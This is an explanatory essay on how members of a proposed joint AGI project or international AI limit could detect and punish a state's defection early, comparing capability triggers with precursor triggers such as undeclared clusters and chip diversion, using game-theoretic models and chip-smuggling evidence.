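# Punishing early steps toward leaving a joint AGI project instead of waiting for capability

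## Why might punishment for leaving a joint AGI project come too late?

In a joint AGI project, several states pool computing power and research to build advanced AI and agree not to run rival programmes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that does a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people can, with some independence. States could also agree on a mutual limit, under which nobody builds beyond a certain point. Under either arrangement, a member that breaks away may gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the others can no longer punish it or catch up, before any penalty takes effect. One proposed remedy is to punish early steps that others can detect, such as building a hidden computing cluster, without waiting for the powerful system that the cluster might produce.

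### What members would promise

No joint AGI project or binding limit between states appears to exist as of November 2026. Perhaps the nearest thing is the Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists its aims as faster scientific discovery, wider access to advanced computing for researchers and new ways to fund science ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House wording reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the two presidents reportedly agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According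 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and Trump still opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. What follows therefore concerns proposals.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a concrete proposal for a mutual limit on AI development. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps) and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025,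 used. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep together more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Members would also halt research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI, and would check on one another by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

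Some proposals would allow building to resume. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The United States and China reach their deal in 2029 and pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. A joint AGI project would need much the same promises, and each member would also have to give up its own frontier programme and trust the shared one.

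### Secret and open defection

Defection here means a member's attempt, secret or open, to build advanced AI outside the agreement. A secret defector runs a covert project, meaning a hidden, state-backed AI programme. Scher and colleagues count covert projects among the main threats to their scheme, alongside countries that never join. An open defector formally withdraws, or turns inspectors away and builds without hiding it.

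Inspections and chip counts are meant to catch covert projects. Scher and colleagues admit that their methods for finding secret violations would not prevent open ones. For those, they rely on export controls and sanctions, with disrupting the offending programme as a fallback. A covert project gains time by hiding but has to stay small or move slowly enough to remain hidden, while an open defector bets that it can finish before the others act.

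A state could do both, preparing in secret and leaving in public once the lead is within reach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that enforce an agreement's rules in their own hardware, describes a case in which a state secretly works out how to get around the limits on its chips. When the other members discover this, their own chips are still limited because they kept to the agreement. They may need more time to remove those limits, and the defector keeps building its lead in the meantime.

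### The time a punishment needs

A penalty can take effect only after a member defects, the other members find out, and they decide what to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US assessment of the START nuclear talks that similarly separated collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures that arrive in time.

It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to decide on punishment. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how American evidence of treaty violations often failed to persuade America's friends. The Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" claims, that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, left many allies doubting whether Washington could keep its facts straight. Roberts adds that some governments find it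 more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it, and that states have little reason to help punish a violation that doesn't endanger them. This lack of incentive might be less of a problem in a joint AGI project, because one member's decisive advantage would endanger all the others at once. Disputes over evidence would probably be worse, since the evidence would concern software in a rival's building.

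Sanctions take time to have an effect because they work through the economy. Sabotage of a data centre could work within days, but Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states can hold each other back by threatening sabotage only while they can clearly see one another's AI projects and have the means to disrupt them.

Breakout time, B, is the time a defector needs to get from its first forbidden step to an advantage that others can no longer counter. (Nuclear analysts use the term for the time a state needs to make enough material for one bomb.) Response time, R, is the time from finding a violation to imposing a penalty that hurts the defector, including the time spent deciding. The response window is W = B − R. Punishment comes too late unless the violation is found within W of the first forbidden step.

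Suppose a defector needs twelve months to reach a decisive advantage, and the other members need two months to agree on a penalty and five more for it to take effect. They then have a five-month window to detect the defection. An inspector who finds the hidden cluster in month four is in time, but finding it in month six is too late, however good the evidence. Gan, who models this calculation formally, adds that the window narrows as an agreement ages. Chips keep accumulating while everybody complies, so a state that cheats later can reach the frozen frontier in less time.

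How long breakout takes depends partly on design. Scher and colleagues raise the objection to their own draft that, as long as AI chips exist, a determined state might build superintelligence too quickly for anyone to stop it. If governments scrapped the chips and their supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips anyway so that people can go on using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues hope that strong verification and a will to enforce will be enough.

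In Gan's model, the follower catches up faster the more its computing power resembles the leader's, and a rival already at the same capability leaves even less time to respond. Members of a joint project would presumably be very similar, since each would have most of the shared laboratory's knowledge. A member that left would start from the project's most advanced work and need only the computing power. Much would then depend on whether the pooled chips were on its territory.

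### Why detection alone does not deter

Fred Iklé made the classic argument about this gap between detecting a violation and responding to it in *After Detection – What?* (1961), published in *Foreign Affairs* while governments argued over whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, considered the debate incomplete. He argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to discourage, get around or absorb the reaction, so planners must also study what a violator "may do to escape the penalty of being detected". His RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had already argued that the risk of being caught deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

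Iklé did not expect much from economic and political sanctions. Roberts recounts that he thought they would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them to protect policies that seemed more promising than "countering an accomplished evasion". He divided military measures into restorative ones, which bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. He considered restoration alone a poor deterrent because a violator gains if it escapes notice and only returns to its starting position if caught, which he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought deterrence required states willing to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

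For an AI agreement, restoration would mean that the other members restart their own programmes. In Gan's model, the threat of that response can deter cheating because both countries do better under the agreement than in a race, so a cheat who is caught loses by sending everyone back to racing. This result depends on assumed national payoffs, though, and a government that believed it would win the race might see little to lose. The restart must also come in time, and AI makes Iklé's problem harder here. The cheat he described was at worst even with the other side once caught, but a defector that already holds a decisive advantage stays ahead after the others find out, because they can no longer restore the balance by restarting their programmes.

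### Waiting for the capability

The obvious rule would punish the capability that members fear. Such a rule, called a capability trigger, punishes a state once its AI system is found to have reached a stated level of ability. The AI industry is already discussing capability thresholds. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. It suggests measuring progress chiefly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's thresholds would determine when developers may proceed and would not penalize states, but a treaty could set its thresholds in the same way.

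However, people can only score a system they can run. The members of a joint project can test the shared model whenever they like, but the model they would need to score is in a defector's hidden data centre. Even companies in the same industry know little about each other's work. OpenAI writes that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

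The finding also comes late because nobody can measure an ability before the system has it. Under a capability trigger, the others lose response time while the defector builds the system and then until they learn of it. In the invented example, if the defector's system crosses the line in month ten and the others learn of it at once, they have two months left for a response that takes seven. There may be few warning signs beforehand. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and they worry that AI able to do AI research could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years. They propose stopping before the dangerous system exists, arguing that afterward governments must control its use as well as the training of its successors, which is much more intrusive.

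By then the defector may also be able to withstand the penalty. Its AI might defend its networks against sabotage or help its economy cope with sanctions. How much protection AGI would provide is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or a perfect shield against its missiles. If he is right, a defector could not escape every possible penalty. That helps members with nuclear weapons more than the rest, and a threat of nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe. Fearon's argument weakens the claim that a defector could dominate everyone, but it gives much less reason to think that sanctions would still work.

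Still, a capability trigger has advantages. It is closest to the harm, so there is less to dispute when a state crosses it. It is also hard to cross innocently, because building a large data centre for weather forecasting or hospital records does not produce a system above the capability threshold. And it keeps working when the methods for building AI change. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year, so a limit on cluster size has to tighten every year to keep catching the same systems. A capability trigger also catches a defector that has found a way to do without a large cluster.

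### Acting on an earlier step

A precursor trigger is a rule that punishes an earlier, observable step toward such a system. Discussions usually turn on these steps:

- **An undeclared cluster.** This is a group of linked AI chips, above a size that must be reported, which its owner has not reported. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and bans any such group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, whatever the chips are doing.
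- **Large chip purchases.** A member buys, or obtains through intermediaries, far more AI chips than its declared work needs. Few companies make advanced chips, so others have some chance of noticing.
- **A withdrawal notice.** A member announces that it will leave. Nobody has to detect anything, but the state chooses the moment, and may have prepared for it.

All of these can come well before a finished system, which leaves more of the breakout time for the response. They are also much weaker evidence that a state means to leave. Hiding a cluster breaks the agreement, but the owner may be hiding ordinary military computing. A large chip order may be legal, and a state may give notice because of a quarrel over money or votes. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has infrastructure that outsiders can recognise, whereas the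 civilian and military uses of AI are deeply mixed and often identical in function. Outsiders who see a cluster therefore learn little about its purpose. Members who adopt a precursor trigger would act earlier and on weaker evidence. They would sometimes punish a state that meant to keep its word, but the penalty would come while it could still change the outcome.

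## How much does an earlier trigger gain?

An earlier trigger gains the time between the early step and the finished system, minus any extra time the other members need to notice that step. The gain can be more than a year if the defector has to build a data centre, but may be close to zero if it already has the chips. Acting early also reduces the penalty needed, because a state that has only begun construction gives up less by stopping than one that is weeks from a decisive advantage.

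### Counting the months

The margin is the time the other members have to spare after they have done everything a response requires:

margin = time from the trigger step to decisive advantage − detection lag − decision time − time the penalty needs to work

The detection lag is the time between a state taking a step and the other members learning of it. A negative margin means the penalty comes too late.

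Suppose a state has no cluster of its own when it leaves a joint AGI project. It spends 12 months building one and six months training on it, and its system then crosses the agreed capability line. The state uses that system to speed up its research and has a decisive advantage two months later. The other members need two months to agree on a penalty, which takes another six months to work. These figures are only illustrative.

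Under a capability trigger, the members have no violation to find until month 18, two months before decisive advantage. If they learn of the system one month later, the margin is 2 − 1 − 2 − 6 = −7 months, so the penalty starts to work seven months after the defector is out of reach. Under a trigger on cluster construction, the count starts 20 months before decisive advantage. A hidden building site probably takes longer to notice than a working superhuman system, but even with a four-month lag, the margin is 20 − 4 − 2 − 6 = +8 months.

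The earlier trigger gains 15 months. Construction starts 18 months before the system crosses the line, but the members lose three of those months to slower detection. Decision time and penalty time don't affect the gain if they are the same under both rules, but they may differ. Members would probably argue longer over a hall full of chips than over a finished system, and if the argument took six months, the margin would fall to +4 months.

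| Case (illustrative, in months) | Trigger step to decisive advantage | Detection lag | Decision | Penalty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −7 |
| Construction trigger, 12-month build | 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 | +8 |
| Construction trigger, 4-month build | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Diverted chips, noticed after 4 months | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Diverted chips, noticed after 1 month | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

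The last two rows describe a member that skips the 12 months of construction by switching a large declared cluster on its territory from permitted work to a forbidden training run. With a four-month lag, the margin is −4 months, so the earlier trigger gains only 3 months instead of 15. Inspectors who visit often might notice within a month, but the margin would still be −1, which is too late. The other members would have to respond faster or make sure beforehand that no member holds enough chips to complete the run alone.

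Construction may also go faster than the example assumes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, and the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. With a four-month build, the members have no time to spare. Smaller sites could be built even faster, but training on them would take longer. The example's four-month lag is only a guess, and how early outsiders can see each kind of step is a separate question.

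### Are the response times realistic?

The two months for a decision look optimistic. American officials defended the emerging deal over Iran's nuclear programme on the ground that Iran would stay at least a year from a bomb, but the time needed to respond to cheating had to be subtracted from that year. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh added up the steps a response would take. (Michael Hayden formerly ran the CIA, and Olli Heinonen formerly led inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.) American agencies might need months to validate a report of cheating. The inspectors would then negotiate with Iran over access, which could also take months, and the Security Council would need at least a few more to agree on a response before new sanctions could begin.

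If each of those stages took three months, the decision would take nine. The construction trigger's margin would shrink from +8 to +1, and the capability trigger's margin would be −14. A slow coalition therefore needs an early trigger more, but its delay can also use up nearly all of that trigger's margin.

Political reluctance lengthens the delay. According to The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, the governments that negotiate a deal want it to succeed, so they instinctively look away from evidence against it. The essay also warns that Iran moved in small increments and avoided blatant violations. A defector from an AI agreement could do the same, for instance by adding undeclared chips a few racks at a time, and the other members would then have to argue about when the violation occurred.

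Supporters of the Iran deal had a reasonable answer on one term of the sum, detection lag. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Senate Testimony Iran Nuclear Agreement One Year Later* argues that the deal had lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and that close monitoring left nearly all of that year for a response. This is plausible for sites where inspectors are already present, and a joint AGI project could have inspectors in every declared data centre. Detection would take longer at an undeclared site, and good monitoring doesn't make governments decide faster in either case.

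The six months allowed for the penalty to work are probably optimistic too, if the penalty is an economic sanction. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995), in *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, found that more than half of the successful sanctions in a standard database took two years or more, though they caution that the durations are rough. They argue that a target needs time to learn that the threat is real, but also uses that time to adjust its economy and reduce the damage. Some sanctions did work almost at once, including American measures against South Korea in 1975. If the penalty takes 24 months, even the construction trigger has a margin of −10 months, and a trigger would have to fire on a step taken at least 30 months before decisive advantage.

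A sanction that works by changing a government's mind will usually be too slow, however early the trigger. But cutting off chip deliveries can slow its project even if the government doesn't change its mind.

### What a longer window is worth

Members can't tell from the margin whether they can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works this out for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months. Either country can secretly continue, and if the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race.

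Each country has four possible payoffs. Gan assumes that a country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at 4, and that it gets half of that control if both countries pause or both develop AI. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both pause, 80% if one develops AI and 60% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
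|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from pausing together.

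Monitoring can change the result. Suppose it produces m findings a month on average against a cheat, arriving at random, and that the other country must receive one within a response window of w months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that gets away with it receives 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up in the race with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is no more than the 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Rearranging gives

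m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Here 2.2 is how much a successful breakout adds to the race payoff, and 1.5 is how much cooperation adds to it, so ξ measures how tempting it is to break out. Because the window is in the denominator, halving it doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence.

At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the countries a 12-month window, so they need only 0.0319 findings a month. A state that cheated would have just a 32% chance of being caught in time, but the loss from falling back into a race is large enough that cheating still isn't worth the risk. This deters a government that weighs the risks as Gan assumes, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

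The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Gan sets its up-front cost to each country at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Before that cost, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so each country would rather have no agreement than accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

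The window shrinks as the pause goes on, because computing power doubles every six months in the model:

| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay. They would keep the agreement until month 18.9 at the latest. These figures assume that a country can restart the moment it learns of the cheating. If restarting takes one month, the date moves to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9, so each month of delay ends the agreement about four months sooner. The eight months that the earlier example allows for deciding and punishing would rule out an agreement from the start, because an agreement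 would then work only if the follower needed at least 14.89 months to catch up, and it needs only 12.

Members of a joint AGI project would be closer to Gan's case of rivals with equal capability. Any secret progress then puts the cheat ahead at once, and if being ahead is enough to win, the window is zero and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If it takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and by month 24 the window is down to 3.86 months. If six months of progress is decisive, an agreement never becomes worthwhile. Much depends on whether a lead of a few months in AI can be decisive, and nobody has good evidence on that.

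### Adding construction to the model

Gan doesn't model construction. His follower trains on computing power it already has, so it resembles the member that diverts declared chips. The extension below, which isn't in Gan's paper, adds a building period before the training run and assumes that the same monitoring can catch the cheat during both.

Suppose a follower has to spend six months on construction that others can observe, and it finishes in month 24. The window grows from 5.74 to 11.74 months, so the monitoring needed falls from 0.0667 to 0.383/11.74 = 0.0326 findings a month, well under the ceiling of 0.0556. Both countries would now rather pay for the monitoring than race. Without the earlier trigger, the agreement would have stopped being worth it five months before.

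This follower starts building in month 18. If it starts in month 24 instead, it begins training in month 30, when there are more chips and catching up takes only about four and a half months. The window is then roughly 10.5 months, and the countries need about 0.036 findings a month, which is still under the ceiling.

Monitors might be worse at detecting construction than training. If they detect construction at half the rate, the six months count as three, and the requirement for the follower that finishes building in month 24 rises to 0.0438. The agreement remains workable as long as monitors are at least about a fifth as good at detecting construction as training. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the exercise, because an early trigger can be useful without excellent detection.

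For equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive, six months of construction ending in month 24 would lengthen the window from 3.86 to 9.86 months and make the agreement feasible again. Where any lead is decisive, the window would be only the six months of construction, short of the 6.89 months needed. The window would not lengthen for a member that already has enough chips.

An affordable agreement can still leave a large chance that a breakout succeeds. If the countries spend as much as they are willing to, the chance of catching the follower in time rises from 27% with a 5.74-month window to 48% with an 11.74-month window. Reaching 90% would take a window of about 41 months, longer than the pause itself. Members who want to stop a breakout, not just make it a bad bet, would need much cheaper monitoring as well as an early trigger.

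These results all depend on assumed inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The dates are sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible. The general claim that a longer window makes deterrence easier is much more reliable than any particular month.

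The model also leaves out false findings. This matters little when a finding means a secret training run, but it is a serious omission when a finding means a building site, because many building sites have innocent purposes.

In the model, the only punishment for cheating is a return to racing. Before monitoring costs, a caught cheat gets 1.0, the same as it would have had without an agreement, and the country that catches it also drops to 1.0, from 2.5. Few governments would want to give up that much over a half-built data centre. Cutting off chips might hurt the punisher less, but it could also fail to stop the project, and the model cannot represent that.

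Finally, Gan treats the paused leader as having lost once the follower overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the whole 36 months does overtake, but the leader still reaches the strongest level of AI in the model first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower gains mostly by copying the leader, and once it is ahead it has nobody to copy. Overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to sabotage the other country's programme. If it isn't, members have more time than the model implies, and an early trigger is less urgent.

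### Why a smaller penalty may be enough

An early trigger gives members more credible threats as well as more time. Members can credibly threaten only penalties they would carry out, and the penalty needed to make a defector stop grows as its project advances.

Suppose a decisive advantage is worth 100 to a defector, compared with staying in the agreement. Early on, it thinks it has a 30% chance of success and still has to spend 20, so carrying on is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Near the end, it has a 90% chance and only 2 left to spend, so carrying on is worth 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88. These numbers are invented, but in most projects carrying on would become more valuable as the work advances. At the start, any penalty above 10 should make the defector stop. Near the end, the penalty has to be almost nine times as large, and the members might have nothing of that size short of war. The defector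 can't recover money it has already spent, so that money should affect its decision only by reducing what is left to spend. Leaders who have staked their reputation on a project may also find it harder to abandon.

Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk reach a compatible result for sanctions in general. In their model, a target eventually complies if the damage it can't avoid by adjusting its economy exceeds its gain from the misconduct. A defector close to finishing has more to gain, and it has probably had longer to adjust, so it can avoid more of the damage.

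Early in a project, the defector also still depends on other countries. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), advanced chips are hard to stockpile because companies have to keep buying new generations to stay competitive, so withholding them keeps a company off the frontier. That argument is strongest against a programme that lasts many years. The defector in the earlier example needs one generation of chips for 20 months, and a cutoff does little after those chips are delivered, so members have to act before then. If the trigger is published, a potential defector also knows what to prepare for. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk note that the UN's warnings before it imposes sanctions give the target a way to back down without losing face, but also a reason to stockpile.

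Waiting can also leave members with only the most dangerous threats. States that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects could begin with covert action and keep missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. A defector's defences would presumably be weakest while its data centre was under construction.

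The best evidence for the credibility gain comes from nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt programmes already under way. He argues that states that depend heavily on the United States don't start programmes, so the states that do are those that sanctions hurt least. This supports making a credible threat before anyone defects, but it is weaker support for the idea that a given state is easier to stop early than late, because the states that were deterred differed from those that went ahead. If the same thing happened with AI, the first members to build secret clusters would be those that expected to withstand the penalty, and an early trigger would have less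 effect on them than the calculations above suggest.

The size of the penalty also matters to the countries imposing it. In Gan's model, a country restarts after catching a cheat only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk of racing. With his main numbers, the position is worth 1.2 and the cost and risk total 0.8, so it restarts. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of joint safety research have made a race safer. Catching the cheat at the construction stage doesn't change this, because restarting carries the same cost and risk either way. An early trigger therefore makes members' threats more credible only if they have penalties milder than a race,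 such as stopping chip deliveries or shutting the defector out of the shared model, and are willing to use them when the danger may still be more than a year away.

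## Which steps toward defection can others see, and how early?

Other members can see a large data centre being built months before anyone trains a model in it, and they can sometimes track the chips even earlier. They can also notice when a state turns inspectors away or when its researchers stop publishing. They can't tell from these signs what the state intends, and the earliest signs tend to be the easiest to explain innocently. The largest gap in what they can see is a member that defects using chips it has already declared, because it doesn't need to build or buy anything.

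*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses "verifiability" to mean the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying. To determine this, an observer has to both see a step and connect it to a breach. The lead times below are rough estimates that assume a six-month training run, as in the earlier example, and a building period of four to 12 months. The table omits notices of withdrawal because nobody has to detect them.

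| Step | What others can see, and how | Lead before a usable system | Innocent causes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large undeclared cluster | Construction, power equipment and cooling in satellite images; heat once the chips run | 10–18 months | Fairly common: other industry, ordinary data centres, military computing | Small sites; clusters already declared |
| Buying or diverting chips in bulk | Sales, customs and factory records | 6–18 months, sometimes more | Very common: commercial demand, stockpiling, resale | Chips already in hand; rented computing |
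| Chips missing from the declared stock | Inventory counts, location checks | About 6 months or more | Common: breakdowns, scrapping, bad records | Chips that no record ever covered |
| Turning inspectors away | Known the same day | Anything from none to over a year | Common: trade secrets, military sites, political quarrels | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Research going secret | Gaps in papers, talks and released models | Perhaps a year or more | Very common: commercial secrecy | Work by people who never published |
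| Staff leaving public work | Author lists, interviews, whistleblowers | Perhaps a year or more | Very common: new jobs, permitted secret work | Teams without public profiles |

### Building a cluster

Large AI data centres are hard to miss because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs about twice that per chip to run the servers, network and cooling too. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs roughly 140 megawatts, and the largest AI sites now draw around a gigawatt, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. The owner has to bring in that power through new lines and substations or generate it on site. Nearly all of it leaves the building as heat, through rows of cooling units that commercial satellites can photograph. Epoch AI compiles its figures on frontier data centres largely from satellite images, permits and company statements, so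 outsiders can follow these sites without inspecting them, and governments with better satellites should see more.

The earliest sign of a new data centre may be an application for a grid connection, but a government that was breaking the agreement would be unlikely to publish it. The first visible signs are cleared ground and foundations, followed by power equipment and cooling. Heat appears last, because a hall stays cool until its chips are running. Thermal images can help to tell an idle hall from a busy one and give some idea of how much power it uses, but by then the training run may have started.

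If construction takes as long as the Epoch AI build times given earlier and training takes another six months, the foundations would appear 10 to 18 months before a usable system. Getting the images is probably the easy part, because analysts then have to pick one site out of thousands, work out what it is and persuade other governments. If that takes four months, the fastest builder will have finished construction by then, leaving only the training period for a response.

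Many other facilities look similar to an AI data centre from above. Cryptocurrency mines and commercial data centres have the same cooling equipment, and a smelter can use as much power. A joint AGI project would make the search easier, because members would have a list of declared sites and could concentrate on large power users that aren't on it. An unlisted site might still be a military computing centre or have been left off the list by mistake, and satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks. But the images can give members good grounds for asking to go inside.

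Satellites can detect only clusters above a certain size. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities need about 22 kilowatts, roughly what one public charging post for electric cars delivers. A thousand chips need 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. Satellites could probably help detect violations of a rule about clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but detecting violations of a rule about a few hundred would depend almost entirely on chip records and people inside the country.

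### Following the chips

A defector needs chips before it can train anything, and few companies can supply them. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. The suppliers' sales records therefore cover nearly all chips at first sale, but the records become less reliable as chips pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies.

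The best evidence on how reliably outsiders can track chips comes from American controls on exports to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The official evidence comes from individual indictments. Together with press investigations, these cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court.

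Epoch estimated its total in two ways. The first started from the alleged cases of diversion, discounted them for false allegations, and scaled them up for unnoticed cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The estimates support each other, though they partly draw on the same journalism. Earlier studies gave lower central figures with very wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

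A trigger depends most on the share of chip diversion that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a guess by analogy, as the wide range suggests. Epoch also points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That helps a prosecutor more than it helps members of a joint project, who need to know before the chips are running.

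A rough calculation suggests that a large covert project would be much more likely to leave some trace than a small one. Epoch's largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A covert project of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about ten diversions of that size, and one of 500,000 would need about four. Suppose investigators have an independent one-in-four chance of noticing each diversion. They would notice at least one of the ten 94% of the time, and at least one of the four 68% of the time. If the chance is one in ten, those figures fall to 65% and 34%. These percentages are rough because a state might well be more careful than a trader, and because Epoch's 25% is the share of volume that surfaces, which isn't quite the chance of noticing a scheme.

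The two largest cases show what such a trace looks like. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the allegations public. Governments can therefore know of a problem well before they are ready to prove it, so the detection lag depends on whether the trigger requires knowledge or proof. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 across its sites. The gap of 50,000 is alarming, but Epoch's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them.

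Customs data show a much smaller part of the flow. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half a percent of the alleged Supermicro diversion. Trade records help show routes and the companies behind them, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many chips a state holds.

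Paperwork about the buyer is even weaker evidence. CNAS (2026) warns that chips sold legally to one Chinese company can easily move to another once in the country. It gives the example of Huawei, which probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC before researchers found out in late 2024. A trigger based on chip purchases would have fired in that case, but only after TSMC had delivered the chips.

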